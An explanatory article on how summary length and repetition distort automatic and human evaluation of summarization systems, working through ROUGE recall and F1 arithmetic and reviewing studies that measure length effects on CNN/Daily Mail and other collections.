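# How Length and Repetition Distort the Evaluation of Summaries

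## How summaries are scored, and why their length stopped being fixed

In automatic summarization, a computer program produces a short text that keeps the main content of a longer one. Extractive systems copy sentences or passages from the source, while abstractive systems write new sentences, as people usually do. Researchers score the summaries to find out whether a new system improves on an old one. People can judge the summaries, a program can count the words each one shares with a summary written by a person, or a language model can judge them. Each kind of score can shift with a summary's length and repetition, so a system may score higher by writing more without choosing its content any better. For about fifteen years the field avoided most of this problem by having competing systems write to the same length, but it dropped that rule around 2016.

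### Reference summaries and word overlap

A *reference summary* is a human-written summary against which a system's output is compared. Overlap scoring assumes that the more words a system's summary shares with the reference, the better it is. The usual overlap scores belong to a family called ROUGE. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, offered them as a substitute for manual evaluation, because even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the field's main competition would have taken more than 3,000 hours.

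One of Lin's own examples has the four-word reference "police killed the gunman". A system that writes "police kill the gunman" shares three words with it. Three numbers describe the match:

- *Recall* is the share of the reference's words that the summary contains.
- *Precision* is the share of the summary's words that the reference contains.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower one and so is high only when both are.

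Adding a shorter and a longer summary to Lin's example shows how the three numbers part ways.

| Summary | Words | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gunman killed | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| police kill the gunman | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| police killed the gunman after a bank siege | 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Recall ranks the longest summary first, precision ranks the shortest first, and F1 ranks the one in between first. The counting is crude. "Kill" doesn't count as a match for "killed" unless the program first reduces words to their stems. Another of Lin's examples, "the gunman kill police", shares the same three words with the reference but reverses who shot whom. Some ROUGE metrics account for word order and would distinguish those two, but none of them measures whether a word missing from the reference is a mistake or a useful detail that the reference's writer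 left out.

### How people rate summaries

Researchers most often collect human judgments with a rating scale. Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, had three master's students score summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and also pick the best and worst summary of each document. Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, used a scale of 1 to 7 and included questions on verbosity and unnecessary content, which they hoped would favour shorter summaries. In other schemes, raters count flaws. Radev, Otterbacher and colleagues (2003), in *MEAD ReDUCs*, reprint the twelve-question form that assessors filled in for a 2003 competition. One question is about how many times a summary repeats information unnecessarily.

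A pairwise preference is simpler to give. The rater sees two summaries of the same article and picks the better one. But the rater gives no reason, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the winner had better facts, smoother prose or just more text.

Raters can also work from a list of facts. Somebody first breaks the content of one or more reference summaries into small units, and the rater then checks which units the system's summary expresses. According to Lin, assessors in the early competitions used a single reference per text and averaged the marks over all its units to get a *coverage* score. Passonneau and Nenkova (2003), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries*, proposed a weighted list of units, the "pyramid", for summaries of any length. Coverage is a form of recall that counts facts instead of words. A summary loses no points for material outside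 the list, and a longer summary has more chances to include a listed unit.

A rater also needs the source article to identify invented details, because a reference or fact list may omit details that are true. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore split the work into two tasks. Their annotators checked each summary sentence against the source for factual errors, which gives a faithfulness score. Separately, they checked which key facts from a list followed from the summary's sentences, which gives scores for completeness and conciseness.

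### Fixed lengths in the DUC competitions

Much of this work builds on the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a competition that began in 2001 under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST gave every participating group the same news articles and scored the summaries their systems returned. The organizers set out to study length, among other things. As Over, Dang and Harman (2007) recount in *DUC in context*, the organizers thought users would want to control length, and in 2001 and 2002 they asked for summaries of document sets at 50, 100, 200 and 400 words.

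Every target length needed its own human-written references, which were expensive. *Evaluating Multiple System Summary Lengths* (Shapira, Gabay and colleagues, 2018) gives this cost as the reason DUC and its successor asked for only one summary length per input from 2003 on. The organizers had some justification, since the ranking of systems had seemed to change little with length, but Shapira and colleagues found on re-examination that this agreement was limited.

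For a while NIST also tried to reward brevity. In 2003 it published a length-adjusted coverage score alongside the plain one, which favored summaries under the target length. NIST's *DUC 2004* guidelines dropped that bonus. They are based on a hypothetical application with a fixed amount of space for a summary, where any extra text cannot appear and a shorter summary wastes room. NIST therefore cut every over-long summary at the limit, which was 75 bytes for very short summaries and 665 bytes for short ones. It scored four of that year's five tasks by ROUGE alone. NIST's *DUC 2005 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* kept the same rule with a 250-word cap and named only recall scores as official.

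Recall is a reasonable choice under such a cap. If two summaries of the same article are each 100 words long, each one's precision is its number of matching words divided by 100, and its recall is the same number divided by the length of the reference. The summary with more matches scores higher on both measures, so precision adds nothing to the ranking. A system gains nothing by writing past the limit and loses by stopping before it, so systems compete mainly on which content they choose.

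A limit in bytes did not make lengths exactly equal, because a system that used shorter words could fit in more of them. Hong, Conroy and colleagues (2014), in *A Repository of State of the Art and Competitive Baseline Summaries*, noted that this variation noticeably changed ROUGE scores, especially recall, so they cut all summaries to 100 words instead. They also found that different papers had reported the same DUC 2004 system's recall on ROUGE-1, which counts single words, as 39.1%, 38.3% and 30.8%, depending on settings such as where the summary was truncated. Still, equal length was the norm well beyond DUC. Sun and colleagues checked seven of the most-cited summarization papers of the period and found that all of them compared systems at the same length, although two measured it in sentences rather than words.

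### Neural systems and the move to F1

The first notable neural summarizer evaluated on the DUC data still followed these rules. Rush, Chopra and Weston (2015), in *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization*, trained a network on about four million pairs of headlines and opening sentences. They cut all outputs after 75 characters so that recall would be "unbiased to length". Sun and colleagues say variable-length summaries began with this paper, which seems slightly too early, because in the model as Rush and colleagues define it, the output length is set before the first word is generated.

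The practice changed with networks that learn when to end a summary. Such a network writes one word at a time, and at each step it can choose a marker that ends the summary. It learns from the training examples when that marker is likely to come. Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, found that their models' headlines averaged 7.8 to 8.3 words with no tuning for length, against about 8.7 in the human-written headlines. A learned stopping point is a poor fit for DUC scoring, where stopping early loses recall and gains nothing. To run their models on the DUC test, the researchers had to block the end marker and make the system produce exactly 30 words for every summary.

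The same paper introduced CNN/Daily Mail, the test collection that much of the later work used. It pairs news stories averaging 766 words with the bullet-point highlights from the two news sites, which average 53 words over three or four sentences. On this collection and their headline data, Nallapati and colleagues dropped the length cap and scored whole summaries by F1. They argued briefly that to measure recall at a limited length, researchers must pick a limit, which varies between collections and makes results hard to compare. Recall without a limit "unfairly favors longer summaries". F1, they wrote, solves the problem because "it can penalize longer summaries, while not imposing a specific length restriction".

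The first two points are sound. The third depends on the word "can", because a longer summary loses precision only if its added words match the reference less often than the earlier ones did, and even then F1 falls only if the loss in precision outweighs the gain in recall. In the table above, the eight-word summary scored lower for this reason, but the two-word summary would have scored higher with four words. Whether F1 discourages long summaries therefore depends on how long real summaries are and how often their extra words match the reference. Later sections test the claim against both.

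Other researchers quickly adopted the new measure. *SummaRuNNer* (2016) uses F1 to compare its extractive system with the work of Nallapati and colleagues, and repeats the argument that neural models can learn when to stop. That argument did not apply to SummaRuNNer itself, which always returned its three top-scoring sentences, and the paper concedes that this favoured recall at the expense of precision. *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention* (2017) reports results without the 75-byte cut because its model kept summaries short unaided. A few papers did not adopt F1. *SummAE* (2019) reports only recall, and truncates each output to its first sentence and at most 20 words to avoid favouring models that write too much. According to Sun and colleagues, though, most of the neural literature adopted F1 without further discussion.

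Letting length vary has some advantages. Sun and colleagues, who worry more than most about the consequences, cite earlier studies in which people wanted summaries of different lengths depending on what they were looking for, and in which variable-length summaries served readers better in practical tasks. A uniform cap makes systems easier to compare fairly, but under one, a system gets no credit for being able to judge how long each article's summary should be.

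Researchers still use overlap scores, even though the systems they were built for have been replaced. Casola and colleagues surveyed summarization papers from recent proceedings of three language-technology conferences and found ROUGE in 79% of them. BERTScore, which compares words by numerical representations of their meaning instead of their spelling, appeared in 44%. Many researchers now also use an *AI judge*, a language model prompted to rate or compare texts, and in about two thirds of those cases the judge works without a reference summary. Min and colleagues describe a shift in human evaluation from rating whole summaries on a scale toward checking single sentences and facts. The old length limit has not come back with any of these methods.

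### Length as a confound

When summaries differ in length, a difference in score can reflect length as well as the choice of content. For example, two systems might summarize the same article, for which the reference summary has 53 words. System A writes 45 words, of which 20 match the reference, for an F1 of 0.41. System B writes 70 words, of which 27 match, for an F1 of 0.44. If A had also written 70 words and found 10 more matches in the extra 25, a slightly lower rate than in its first 45, its F1 would have been 0.49. A reader who sees only the published scores of 0.41 and 0.44 therefore cannot tell whether B is better at finding what matters or just wrote more.

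Length here is a *confound*, a factor that differs between the systems and changes the score, so that its effect looks like a difference in the quality being studied. Sun and colleagues point out that researchers on sentence compression, the task of shortening single sentences, had recognized this problem years earlier.

Redundancy can confound a comparison in the same way, and it is easy to mistake for length. *Length* is the number of words in a summary. *Redundancy* is content that repeats what the summary has already said, in the same or other words. *Padding* is any added text that makes a summary longer without adding relevant information, whether it is redundant or irrelevant.

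Three eight-word summaries of the shooting show why the distinction matters. "Police killed the gunman after a bank siege" adds a relevant detail to the four-word reference. "Police killed the gunman; officers shot him dead" repeats the same fact. "Police killed the gunman; Friday's weather was mild" adds an irrelevant one. Only the last two contain padding, but all three have a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67. Returning to the DUC rule would not separate them either, because they are already the same length.

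## How ROUGE responds to extra and repeated words

Nallapati and colleagues chose F1 because it "can" penalize longer summaries. Extra text lowers F1 only if the share of its words that match the reference is below half the summary's current F1. If a summary scores 0.40, adding a sentence raises its score whenever more than one in five of the sentence's words match. A sentence that repeats a point the summary has already made can reach that rate.

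### What ROUGE counts

Lin defined *ROUGE-N* as recall over n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words.

When a word occurs several times in either text, the number of matches is the smaller of its counts in the summary and the reference, as Hal Daumé (2008) explains in *More complaining about automatic evaluation*, a blog post about a summarizer Daumé had entered in DUC. This number is the *clipped count*. If the reference contains "gunman" once and the summary contains it three times, the summary gets one match. If the reference contains "the" four times, the summary can get up to four matches for it. Clipping lowers the precision of "gunman gunman gunman gunman" against "police killed the gunman" from 1 to 0.25.

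*ROUGE-L* uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. "Police kill the gunman" shares the subsequence "police the gunman" with the reference "police killed the gunman". When a summary has several sentences, Lin compares each reference sentence with every summary sentence and counts the reference words that belong to at least one of the resulting subsequences.

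Early versions of Lin's program reported only recall, because DUC limited the length of summaries. The 2005 release added precision and F-measure for evaluations without a limit, according to its notes, *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package*. Without a limit, a system can lengthen its summary and never lower its recall, because added words can't reduce the clipped matches and the reference stays the same length.

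Without a length limit, a system can easily fool the recall-only versions of ROUGE by submitting the whole article. Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, found that about three quarters of the words in reference summaries also occur in the source article. At CNN/Daily Mail's average lengths, the unedited article would get a recall of about 0.75 and an F1 of about 0.10. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, warn that recall-based ROUGE "might not penalize a summary for being too long", and it cannot do so when counts are clipped and the reference is fixed.

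### When extra words raise F1

Suppose a summary has s words, the reference has r words, and m words match. Precision is m/s and recall is m/r, and their harmonic mean simplifies to

F1 = 2m / (s + r)

Now add k words, of which j produce new matches. The new score is 2(m + j) / (s + r + k). It is higher than the old one if

2(m + j) / (s + r + k) > 2m / (s + r)

Multiplying out and cancelling the common terms leaves j(s + r) > mk, which is the same as

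j/k > m / (s + r) = F1/2

The new F1 is a weighted average of the old F1 and twice the match rate of the added words, so adding words raises F1 when twice their match rate is greater than the old F1.

For example, a 50-word summary with 20 words matching a 50-word reference has an F1 of 0.400, so adding text raises the score only if more than 20% of the added words match.

| Summary | Words | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
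|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 20 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 20 more words, 5 matches | 70 | 25 | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.417 |
| 20 more words, 3 matches | 70 | 23 | 0.460 | 0.329 | 0.383 |

The addition with five matches has a match rate of 0.25, below the existing text's 0.40, so it lowers precision but still raises F1.

Added words can always match somewhat less often than the existing ones without lowering F1, because the break-even rate m/(s + r) is smaller than the precision m/s. The shorter the summary is relative to the reference, the less often they need to match. If the summary is half as long as the reference, added words need to match only a third as often as the existing ones. At equal lengths they need to match half as often, and at three times the reference's length, three quarters as often.

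The same threshold appears in research on classifiers, programs that accept or reject items one at a time. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that a classifier with accurate probabilities gets its best F1 by accepting every item whose probability of being correct is more than half of that best F1. It also shows that a classifier with no information should accept everything. The analogy with summaries is loose, since a writer can't add words one by one without regard to grammar, and clipping makes the value of a word depend on what the summary already contains. But it suggests that writing at length helps a system most when it predicts the reference's contents poorly.

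Some evaluations weight recall and precision unequally, using a number β that gives recall more weight when it is above 1. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) writes this score in a form that carries over directly to summaries:

F-beta = (1 + β²)m / (β²r + s)

For F-beta, the same steps give a break-even rate of F/(1 + β²), where F is the current score. With β = 2, the original summary still scores 0.400, but the break-even rate falls from 0.20 to 0.08, so adding the 20 words with three matches now raises the score to 0.426. Lin reports that DUC set β so high that only recall counted, which makes the break-even rate practically zero. Lin's program instead uses a weight called alpha, equal to 1/(1 + β²), so the break-even rate is alpha times the current score. The default alpha of 0.5 gives ordinary F1.

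### Why the score eventually falls

If a system could keep matching two words in every five, longer summaries would score higher until every word in the reference had been matched. In the example, that happens at 125 words, when all 50 reference words have matches and F1 reaches 0.571. Each further word lowers F1 because it increases the denominator but not the numerator. At 200 words, F1 is back to 0.400, the same as for the original 50-word summary, even though the longer summary contains every word of the reference.

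F1 peaks earlier for real summaries. The first few sentences tend to match the names, the main event and many of the common words, so fewer words remain for later sentences to match. F1 stops rising when the fraction of added words that match drops to half the current F1. Sun and colleagues found that F1 on CNN/Daily Mail declined beyond about 100 words, while recall kept rising.

ROUGE-1 recall is *monotone submodular*, meaning that adding a sentence never lowers the score, and a given sentence adds no more after other sentences have been added than it would have before. *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization* (Lin and Bilmes, 2011; this is Hui Lin, not the author of ROUGE) presents functions of this kind for summarization, with a separate term that rewards diversity. ROUGE has no such term. Under clipped recall, repeated words stop adding to the score only because the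 reference has no more occurrences of those words to match.

F1 penalizes length severely when the reference is very short. A summary or answer of s words can match at most the r words in the reference, so its F1 can't exceed 2r/(s + r). A 100-word answer therefore can't reach 0.3 if the reference has 17 words or fewer, even if it contains all of them. This bound helps explain a result in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of factual question answering. The study followed earlier work in using a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.3 as the cutoff for a correct answer, and found that responses longer than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) consistently fell below it, whether or not they were accurate.

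The same study duplicated sentences in model answers and concluded that repetition can manipulate ROUGE. But the reported numbers measure how well a detector of false answers performs, so they don't show that the repeated answers got higher ROUGE scores. After four repetitions, the detector's score rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on one question set.

### Repeating a point in the same or other words

If we add an exact copy of one of its ten-word sentences to the 50-word summary, the repeated names and verbs probably add no matches, because the summary already contains them at least as often as the reference does. But the reference may contain "the" once more than the original summary did, in which case the copy adds one match. The summary then has 60 words and 21 matches. Its F1 falls from 0.400 to 0.382, while its recall rises from 0.40 to 0.42.

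F1 falls here because of clipping. If the copied sentence had four matches the first time, counting them again without clipping would raise F1 to 0.436.

Clipping doesn't stop a summary from raising its score by repeating a fact in different words. Suppose the reference says "police killed the attacker" and the summary says "officers shot the gunman". If the summary adds "police killed the man", it repeats the fact but matches two more reference words, "police" and "killed". A ten-word paraphrase that matches three unused reference words has a match rate of 0.30, above the threshold of 0.20, and raises F1 from 0.400 to 0.418. With only two new matches, F1 would stay at 0.400.

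By comparison, a ten-word sentence with a true and useful detail that the reference omits might match only one common word, and would then score 0.382, the same as the exact copy. F1 can thus score a summary that makes one point in two ways higher than one that makes two points, if the reference mentions only one of them.

The paraphrase can also be read as a legitimate hedge by a system that was unsure which words to use, and the hedge succeeds if one of the two wordings is closer to the reference. But replacing the earlier sentence with the better wording would give a higher F1 than keeping both, as long as the summary kept all of the earlier sentence's other matches.

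### Word pairs and word order

ROUGE-2 has the same break-even rule, but it counts word pairs instead of words. Pairs match less often, so both the scores and the threshold are lower. Suppose 8 of the 49 word pairs in the example match, for a ROUGE-2 F1 of 0.163. Adding ten words adds ten pairs, including the one that spans the join. If the added words are an exact copy and create no new matching pair, the score falls to 0.148. One new match, even of a common pair such as "of the", would instead raise the score from 0.163 to 0.167.

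ROUGE-2 makes matches harder to get but requires fewer of them. It does resist loose fragments better than ROUGE-1. Mu and Lim showed this with a program that deliberately produced bad summaries. The program predicted which of the article's words would appear in the reference, and whether once or twice, then strung together runs of those words copied from the article. Its output included fragments such as "Pietersen scored 170 for Surrey in The."

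Its best version scored 48.18 on ROUGE-1 (on a scale of 0 to 100), against 46.67 for the strongest real summarizer in the comparison. It also won on ROUGE-L but lost on ROUGE-2, with 19.84 against 22.15. These are F1 scores, so ROUGE was still easy to fool after the move away from recall.

The program normally stopped when the remaining runs were shorter than three words. Letting it add two-word runs as well raised ROUGE-1 from 46.71 to 48.18 but lowered ROUGE-2 from 20.39 to 19.84, which fits the break-even rule well. Each two-word run adds two words to the candidate but only one word pair that occurred in the article, because the pair at the join forms by chance. The added words probably matched often enough to raise ROUGE-1, while the added pairs did not match often enough to raise ROUGE-2.

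For ROUGE-L, the new matches in the formula are the words added to the longest common subsequence. Repetition can lengthen this subsequence in a way that has no equivalent in ROUGE-1. In Lin's example, "the gunman police killed" contains all four words of the reference "police killed the gunman", but their longest common subsequence is only two words, either "the gunman" or "police killed". Writing the text twice in a row puts "police killed" from the first copy before "the gunman" from the second, which lengthens the common subsequence to four words.

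| Text | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the gunman police killed | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| the gunman police killed the gunman police killed | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

ROUGE-L rises here only if the program treats both copies as one sequence. If it treats them as separate sentences, each copy matches the same two words, and ROUGE-L falls to 0.33. How the text is split into sentences can therefore determine whether repetition raises or lowers the score.

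Partial repetition can raise the score even across separate sentences. In another of Lin's examples, one summary sentence matches the first two words of a five-word reference, and a second matches the first, third and fifth. The second sentence repeats one match but adds two, so including it raises ROUGE-L recall from 2/5 to 4/5 and F1 from 0.40 to 0.53.

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) tested repetition directly in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, though on paragraph-length answers to questions rather than on summaries. On their validation questions, a response containing only the question copied five times scored a ROUGE-L of 20.0, while RAG, a system that retrieves documents and writes an answer from them, scored 16.1. The question shares names and topic words with the reference answers, and extra copies create more chances to match those words in the order they appear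 in the reference.

A second test suggests that repetition raised ROUGE-L much less than new text did. Krishna and colleagues cut their own system's answers to a tenth of their length, which lowered ROUGE-L from 24.4 to 17.4. Repeating the shortened answers to restore their full length raised the score only to 18.2, recovering 0.8 of the 7 points lost. Such a small gain would be expected if most of the repeated words had already matched the reference.

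*ROUGE-S*, a less common member of the family, is much more sensitive to length. It counts every pair of words in order, with any gap between them, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the text's length. "Police killed the gunman after a bank siege" has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.67 against the four-word reference. Its ROUGE-S F1 is only 0.35, because just 6 of its 28 ordered pairs match. Lin's program can also limit the gap, which brings the growth in pairs much closer to linear.

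### Repetition under a length limit

Without a length limit, adding a repeated sentence raises F1 if its match rate exceeds half the current F1. Under a fixed limit, the repeated sentence replaces another one, so it raises the score only if it matches more often than the sentence it replaces. Lin's program can enforce a limit by scoring only the first n words or bytes, in which case an early repetition pushes later content past the cutoff.

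In the running example, an average ten-word sentence has four matches. The table compares adding a sentence to the 50-word summary with replacing an average sentence with it.

| Ten-word sentence | New matches | F1 if added | F1 if it replaces an average sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New point | 4 | 0.436 | 0.400 |
| Paraphrase of an earlier point | 3 | 0.418 | 0.380 |
| Exact repeat | 1 | 0.382 | 0.340 |

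With the length limit, the paraphrase lowers the score instead of raising it. The limit changes recall even more for the exact repeat, which raises recall from 0.40 to 0.42 when added but lowers it to 0.34 when it replaces other text. This is why DUC could rely on recall alone without encouraging systems to repeat themselves freely.

The protection is incomplete because it works only when the system has something better to put in the space. If the only alternative is a minor detail with two matches, the paraphrase with three still scores higher. Daumé found a case of this in a summarizer with a length limit. The system chose one good sentence, then scored the rest partly by their similarity to it. Similarity was meant to lower a sentence's score, but when Daumé tuned its weight to maximize ROUGE, the weight always came out with the opposite sign, so the system preferred sentences similar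 to those it had already chosen.

Daumé blamed the way ROUGE handled multiple reference summaries. According to the post, later versions pooled the n-grams from all the references. If each of four references contains "gunman" once, the pool contains it four times, and a summary that uses the word four times can get four matches. Each copy of a repeated sentence can likewise match the equivalent sentence in a different reference.

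This explanation holds only if the program pools the references, but according to Lin's notes, it averages over them by default and offers the best match as an option. If the program clips against each reference separately before averaging, the second "gunman" adds nothing to the score. Lin's 2004 paper doesn't settle the matter. Its main formula sums over all references, but a later passage takes the best-matching one, an inconsistency that a reader pointed out under Daumé's post. The distinction still matters in practice because Rudd and colleagues, who list sensitivity to length and repetition among the weaknesses of overlap scores, recommend scoring against several varied references, which would let repetition raise scores further if the references are pooled.

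Daumé also plotted the DUC 2006 systems and found that those human assessors rated as less redundant tended to have lower ROUGE-2 scores, though there were few data points. The same reader reported that a DUC 2007 system tuned on ROUGE ranked in the top ten on three ROUGE measures but 27th out of 30 for non-redundancy. Another reader objected that the DUC redundancy question was about wording, such as using a person's full name where a pronoun would do, and did not cover repeated facts.

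Even if the ratings do reflect repeated content, pooling is only one possible cause. Sentences about the central event use words that are likely to appear in any reference. So even with a single reference, a second sentence about that event can match more of the reference's still-unmatched words than a sentence about a side topic can.

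## Measured effects of length on automatic metrics

Adding words to a summary raises its F1 whenever the fraction of them that match the reference is more than half its current F1. Researchers have had to measure how often the words that real systems add reach that rate. They have done so by having the same system write summaries of many lengths, and by comparing longer and shorter summaries of similar articles.

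### The same systems at different lengths

Sun and colleagues varied the length of the summaries that four systems produced for articles in the CNN/Daily Mail test set. The *lead baseline* copies sentences from the start of the article. A random system copies sentences chosen at random, without repeats. TextRank copies the sentences most closely connected to the rest of the article. For these three, the researchers set limits from 50 to 300 words in steps of 20, and each system added only whole sentences that fit. The fourth system, the pointer-generator, is a neural network that writes its own sentences but can also copy words from the article. The researchers controlled its length by setting a minimum and a maximum number of output words. The highest settings were a minimum of 130 words and a maximum of 150.

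Recall rose with length for all four systems, and precision fell. F1 rose steeply at first, then declined slowly as later sentences matched the reference less often. No system did better with summaries over 100 words than with shorter ones. The ROUGE-2 curves had the same shape.

F1 does penalize longer summaries beyond 100 words, as Nallapati and colleagues had argued it could, but the 16 systems that Sun and colleagues compared on this test set averaged between 43 and 85 words. Over that range, the F1 of randomly chosen sentences rose from 0.245 to 0.296, a gain of 5 points on the usual scale of 0 to 100 that required no skill at choosing content. The score kept rising past the average reference length of about 53 words, from 0.273 at 56 words to 0.296 at 82.

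The gain depends slightly on how the random summaries end. When the researchers cut the last sentence to hit the target length exactly, scores ranged from 0.256 to 0.299, a gain of 4.3 points. Either gain is large compared with the differences researchers were reporting as progress, since only 10 points separated the best of the 16 systems from the worst.

Better systems seem to gain less from length, though. Sun and colleagues included TextRank at two lengths, so we can compare it directly with random sentences.

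| System | F1 at 50 words | F1 at 71 words | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.259 | 0.288 | 0.029 |
| TextRank | 0.345 | 0.363 | 0.018 |

If we assume a 53-word reference, slightly more than one in five of the added words matched it, for both random sentences and TextRank. Random sentences needed a match rate of about 13% to keep their score from falling, while TextRank needed 17% because it started from a higher score. The random curve therefore probably overstates how much a good system can gain by writing longer summaries.

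Length also explains only some of the differences between systems. Across the 16 systems, the correlation between average length and F1 is 0.49, just short of conventional statistical significance for so few systems. The highest-scoring system averaged 55 words and reached 0.412, while the first three sentences of the article, at 85 words, scored 0.401. Adding a mechanism to reduce repetition to the pointer-generator raised its F1 from 0.362 to 0.392 and its length from 56 to 62 words. The same increase in length raises the F1 of randomly chosen sentences by only 0.007, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than length.

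Each system chose content the same way at every length, so these curves isolate the effect of length. They don't show whether the higher scores were deserved. A 90-word lead summary contains more of the story than a 50-word one, and some readers would prefer it for that reason.

### When F1 hides a difference in length

Newer systems on the same collection show a different problem: summaries of different lengths can score almost the same. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 systems, all of which wrote longer summaries on average than the 54.93-word average of the references. GSum averaged 77.61 words, about 40% more than GLOBAL's 55.50, but their ROUGE-1 F1 scores were 45.47 and 45.17.

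The break-even rule explains the tie. The calculation below treats each system's averages as if they described one typical summary, so the figures are approximate.

| System | Words | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | 55.5 | 24.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| GSum | 77.6 | 30.1 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

GSum's summaries are 22 words longer than GLOBAL's and contain about five more matches, a rate of 0.235 matches per extra word. At GLOBAL's score, the break-even rate, above which extra words raise F1, is 0.226. The extra text therefore barely changes F1, which hides both the better coverage and the lower precision. A reader with little time and a reader who wants detail would choose different systems, but the F1 scores don't help either of them choose.

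Across all 12 systems, the correlation between length and F1 is close to zero (about −0.1). This is compatible with the earlier curves because these systems score around 45, so their extra words must match at a rate of about 0.23 to raise F1, compared with about 0.14 for random sentences. The systems also differ in much besides length. Given the near-zero correlation, nobody should assume without checking that the longer of two good systems has an advantage in F1.

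### Scoring summaries against the wrong references

In *Length Does Matter*, Guo and Vosoughi (2023) tested whether longer summaries score higher only because they are better. They applied 14 metrics to summaries by three neural models, BART, Longformer and T5, using CNN/Daily Mail, the how-to articles in WikiHow, and a collection of Reddit posts with summaries.

The lengths of the source article and the reference also affect a summary's scores. On CNN/Daily Mail, for example, scores on all the metrics fell as the source articles got longer, even among summaries of similar length. To control for both lengths, the study sorted the articles into ten groups by length, did the same for the references, and compared longer and shorter summaries within each of the 100 combinations. Longer summaries still scored higher on most metrics.

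Next, Guo and Vosoughi shuffled the summaries so that each one was paired with the wrong reference. A summary of a bank siege might now be scored against a reference about a football transfer. A long summary of the siege may be better than a short one, but neither describes the transfer. If the long one still scores higher, the reason must be something other than quality, such as common words that occur in almost any reference.

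To estimate the size of the effect, they trained a Bayesian network to predict each score from the lengths of the article, the reference and the summary. They then raised the length of each summary by ten percentiles, leaving out the longest tenth, and averaged the change in predicted score. The table shows the results for six of the metrics in points out of 100, averaged over the three models. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the references.

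| Metric | CNN/Daily Mail, right | CNN/Daily Mail, wrong | WikiHow, right | WikiHow, wrong | Reddit, right | Reddit, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 1.43 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.39 | 0.18 | 1.17 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| chrF | 1.33 | 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| MoverScore | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
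| BERTScore | 0.27 | −0.42 | 0.26 | −1.05 | −1.10 | −1.12 |

The shortest and longest tenths of the summaries are nine steps of ten percentiles apart, so with the wrong references, ROUGE-1 rises by a total of roughly 4 points on CNN/Daily Mail, 8 on WikiHow and 3 on Reddit. Metrics that require more specific matches gain less. On CNN/Daily Mail, almost all of the rise in ROUGE-2 disappears when the references are wrong, because unrelated news stories share few word pairs. More of the rise remains on WikiHow, perhaps because instructions reuse the same phrases. chrF counts runs of characters instead of words, so almost any two texts match in part, and it gains the most of any metric with the wrong references on two of the three collections.

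BLANC uses no reference summary and instead measures how much a summary helps a language model with comprehension tasks on the source document. On CNN/Daily Mail, it rose by 0.91 points per step in length when summaries were paired with their own articles, but by only 0.04 when the pairings were shuffled. Longer summaries thus helped mainly when they were about the right article, which is a more defensible reason for a higher score than length alone.

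If the scores are F1, 64% (0.46 divided by 0.72) is probably too high an estimate of the share of ROUGE-1's rise on CNN/Daily Mail that has nothing to do with quality. The shuffled pairs score lower because their references are wrong, and added words raise a low F1 score more easily than a high one.

Guo and Vosoughi don't state whether their ROUGE figures are F1 or recall, which matters because recall should rise with length. This is less of a concern for the chrF results because chrF is an F-score by definition, although its usual settings favor recall.

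The two studies complement each other. Sun and colleagues set the length of the summaries, so they know that length caused the change in scores, but they can't tell padding from useful content. Guo and Vosoughi can show that scores still rise with length when there is no useful content, but they let the models decide how much to write. The longer summaries may therefore differ from the others in ways that the length groups don't capture, and they acknowledge that unknown factors remain. They also group summaries by length percentile rather than word count, so the larger figure for WikiHow doesn't prove that each extra word has a larger effect there.

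### Metrics based on embeddings

In the shuffling test, BERTScore fell with length, while the other metrics rose or barely changed. BERTScore compares *embeddings*, which are numerical representations of meaning that a neural network can produce for single words or whole texts. Researchers measure the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Metrics use embeddings in different ways, and length doesn't affect all these metrics alike.

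The simplest way to compare two texts by meaning is to turn each into a single embedding and measure how similar the embeddings are. Sun and colleagues did this for lead summaries and their references, using five kinds of embedding. All five similarities rose with length up to about 100 words. After that, four stayed level and one dipped slightly. Comparing meaning instead of word overlap therefore didn't remove the effect of length.

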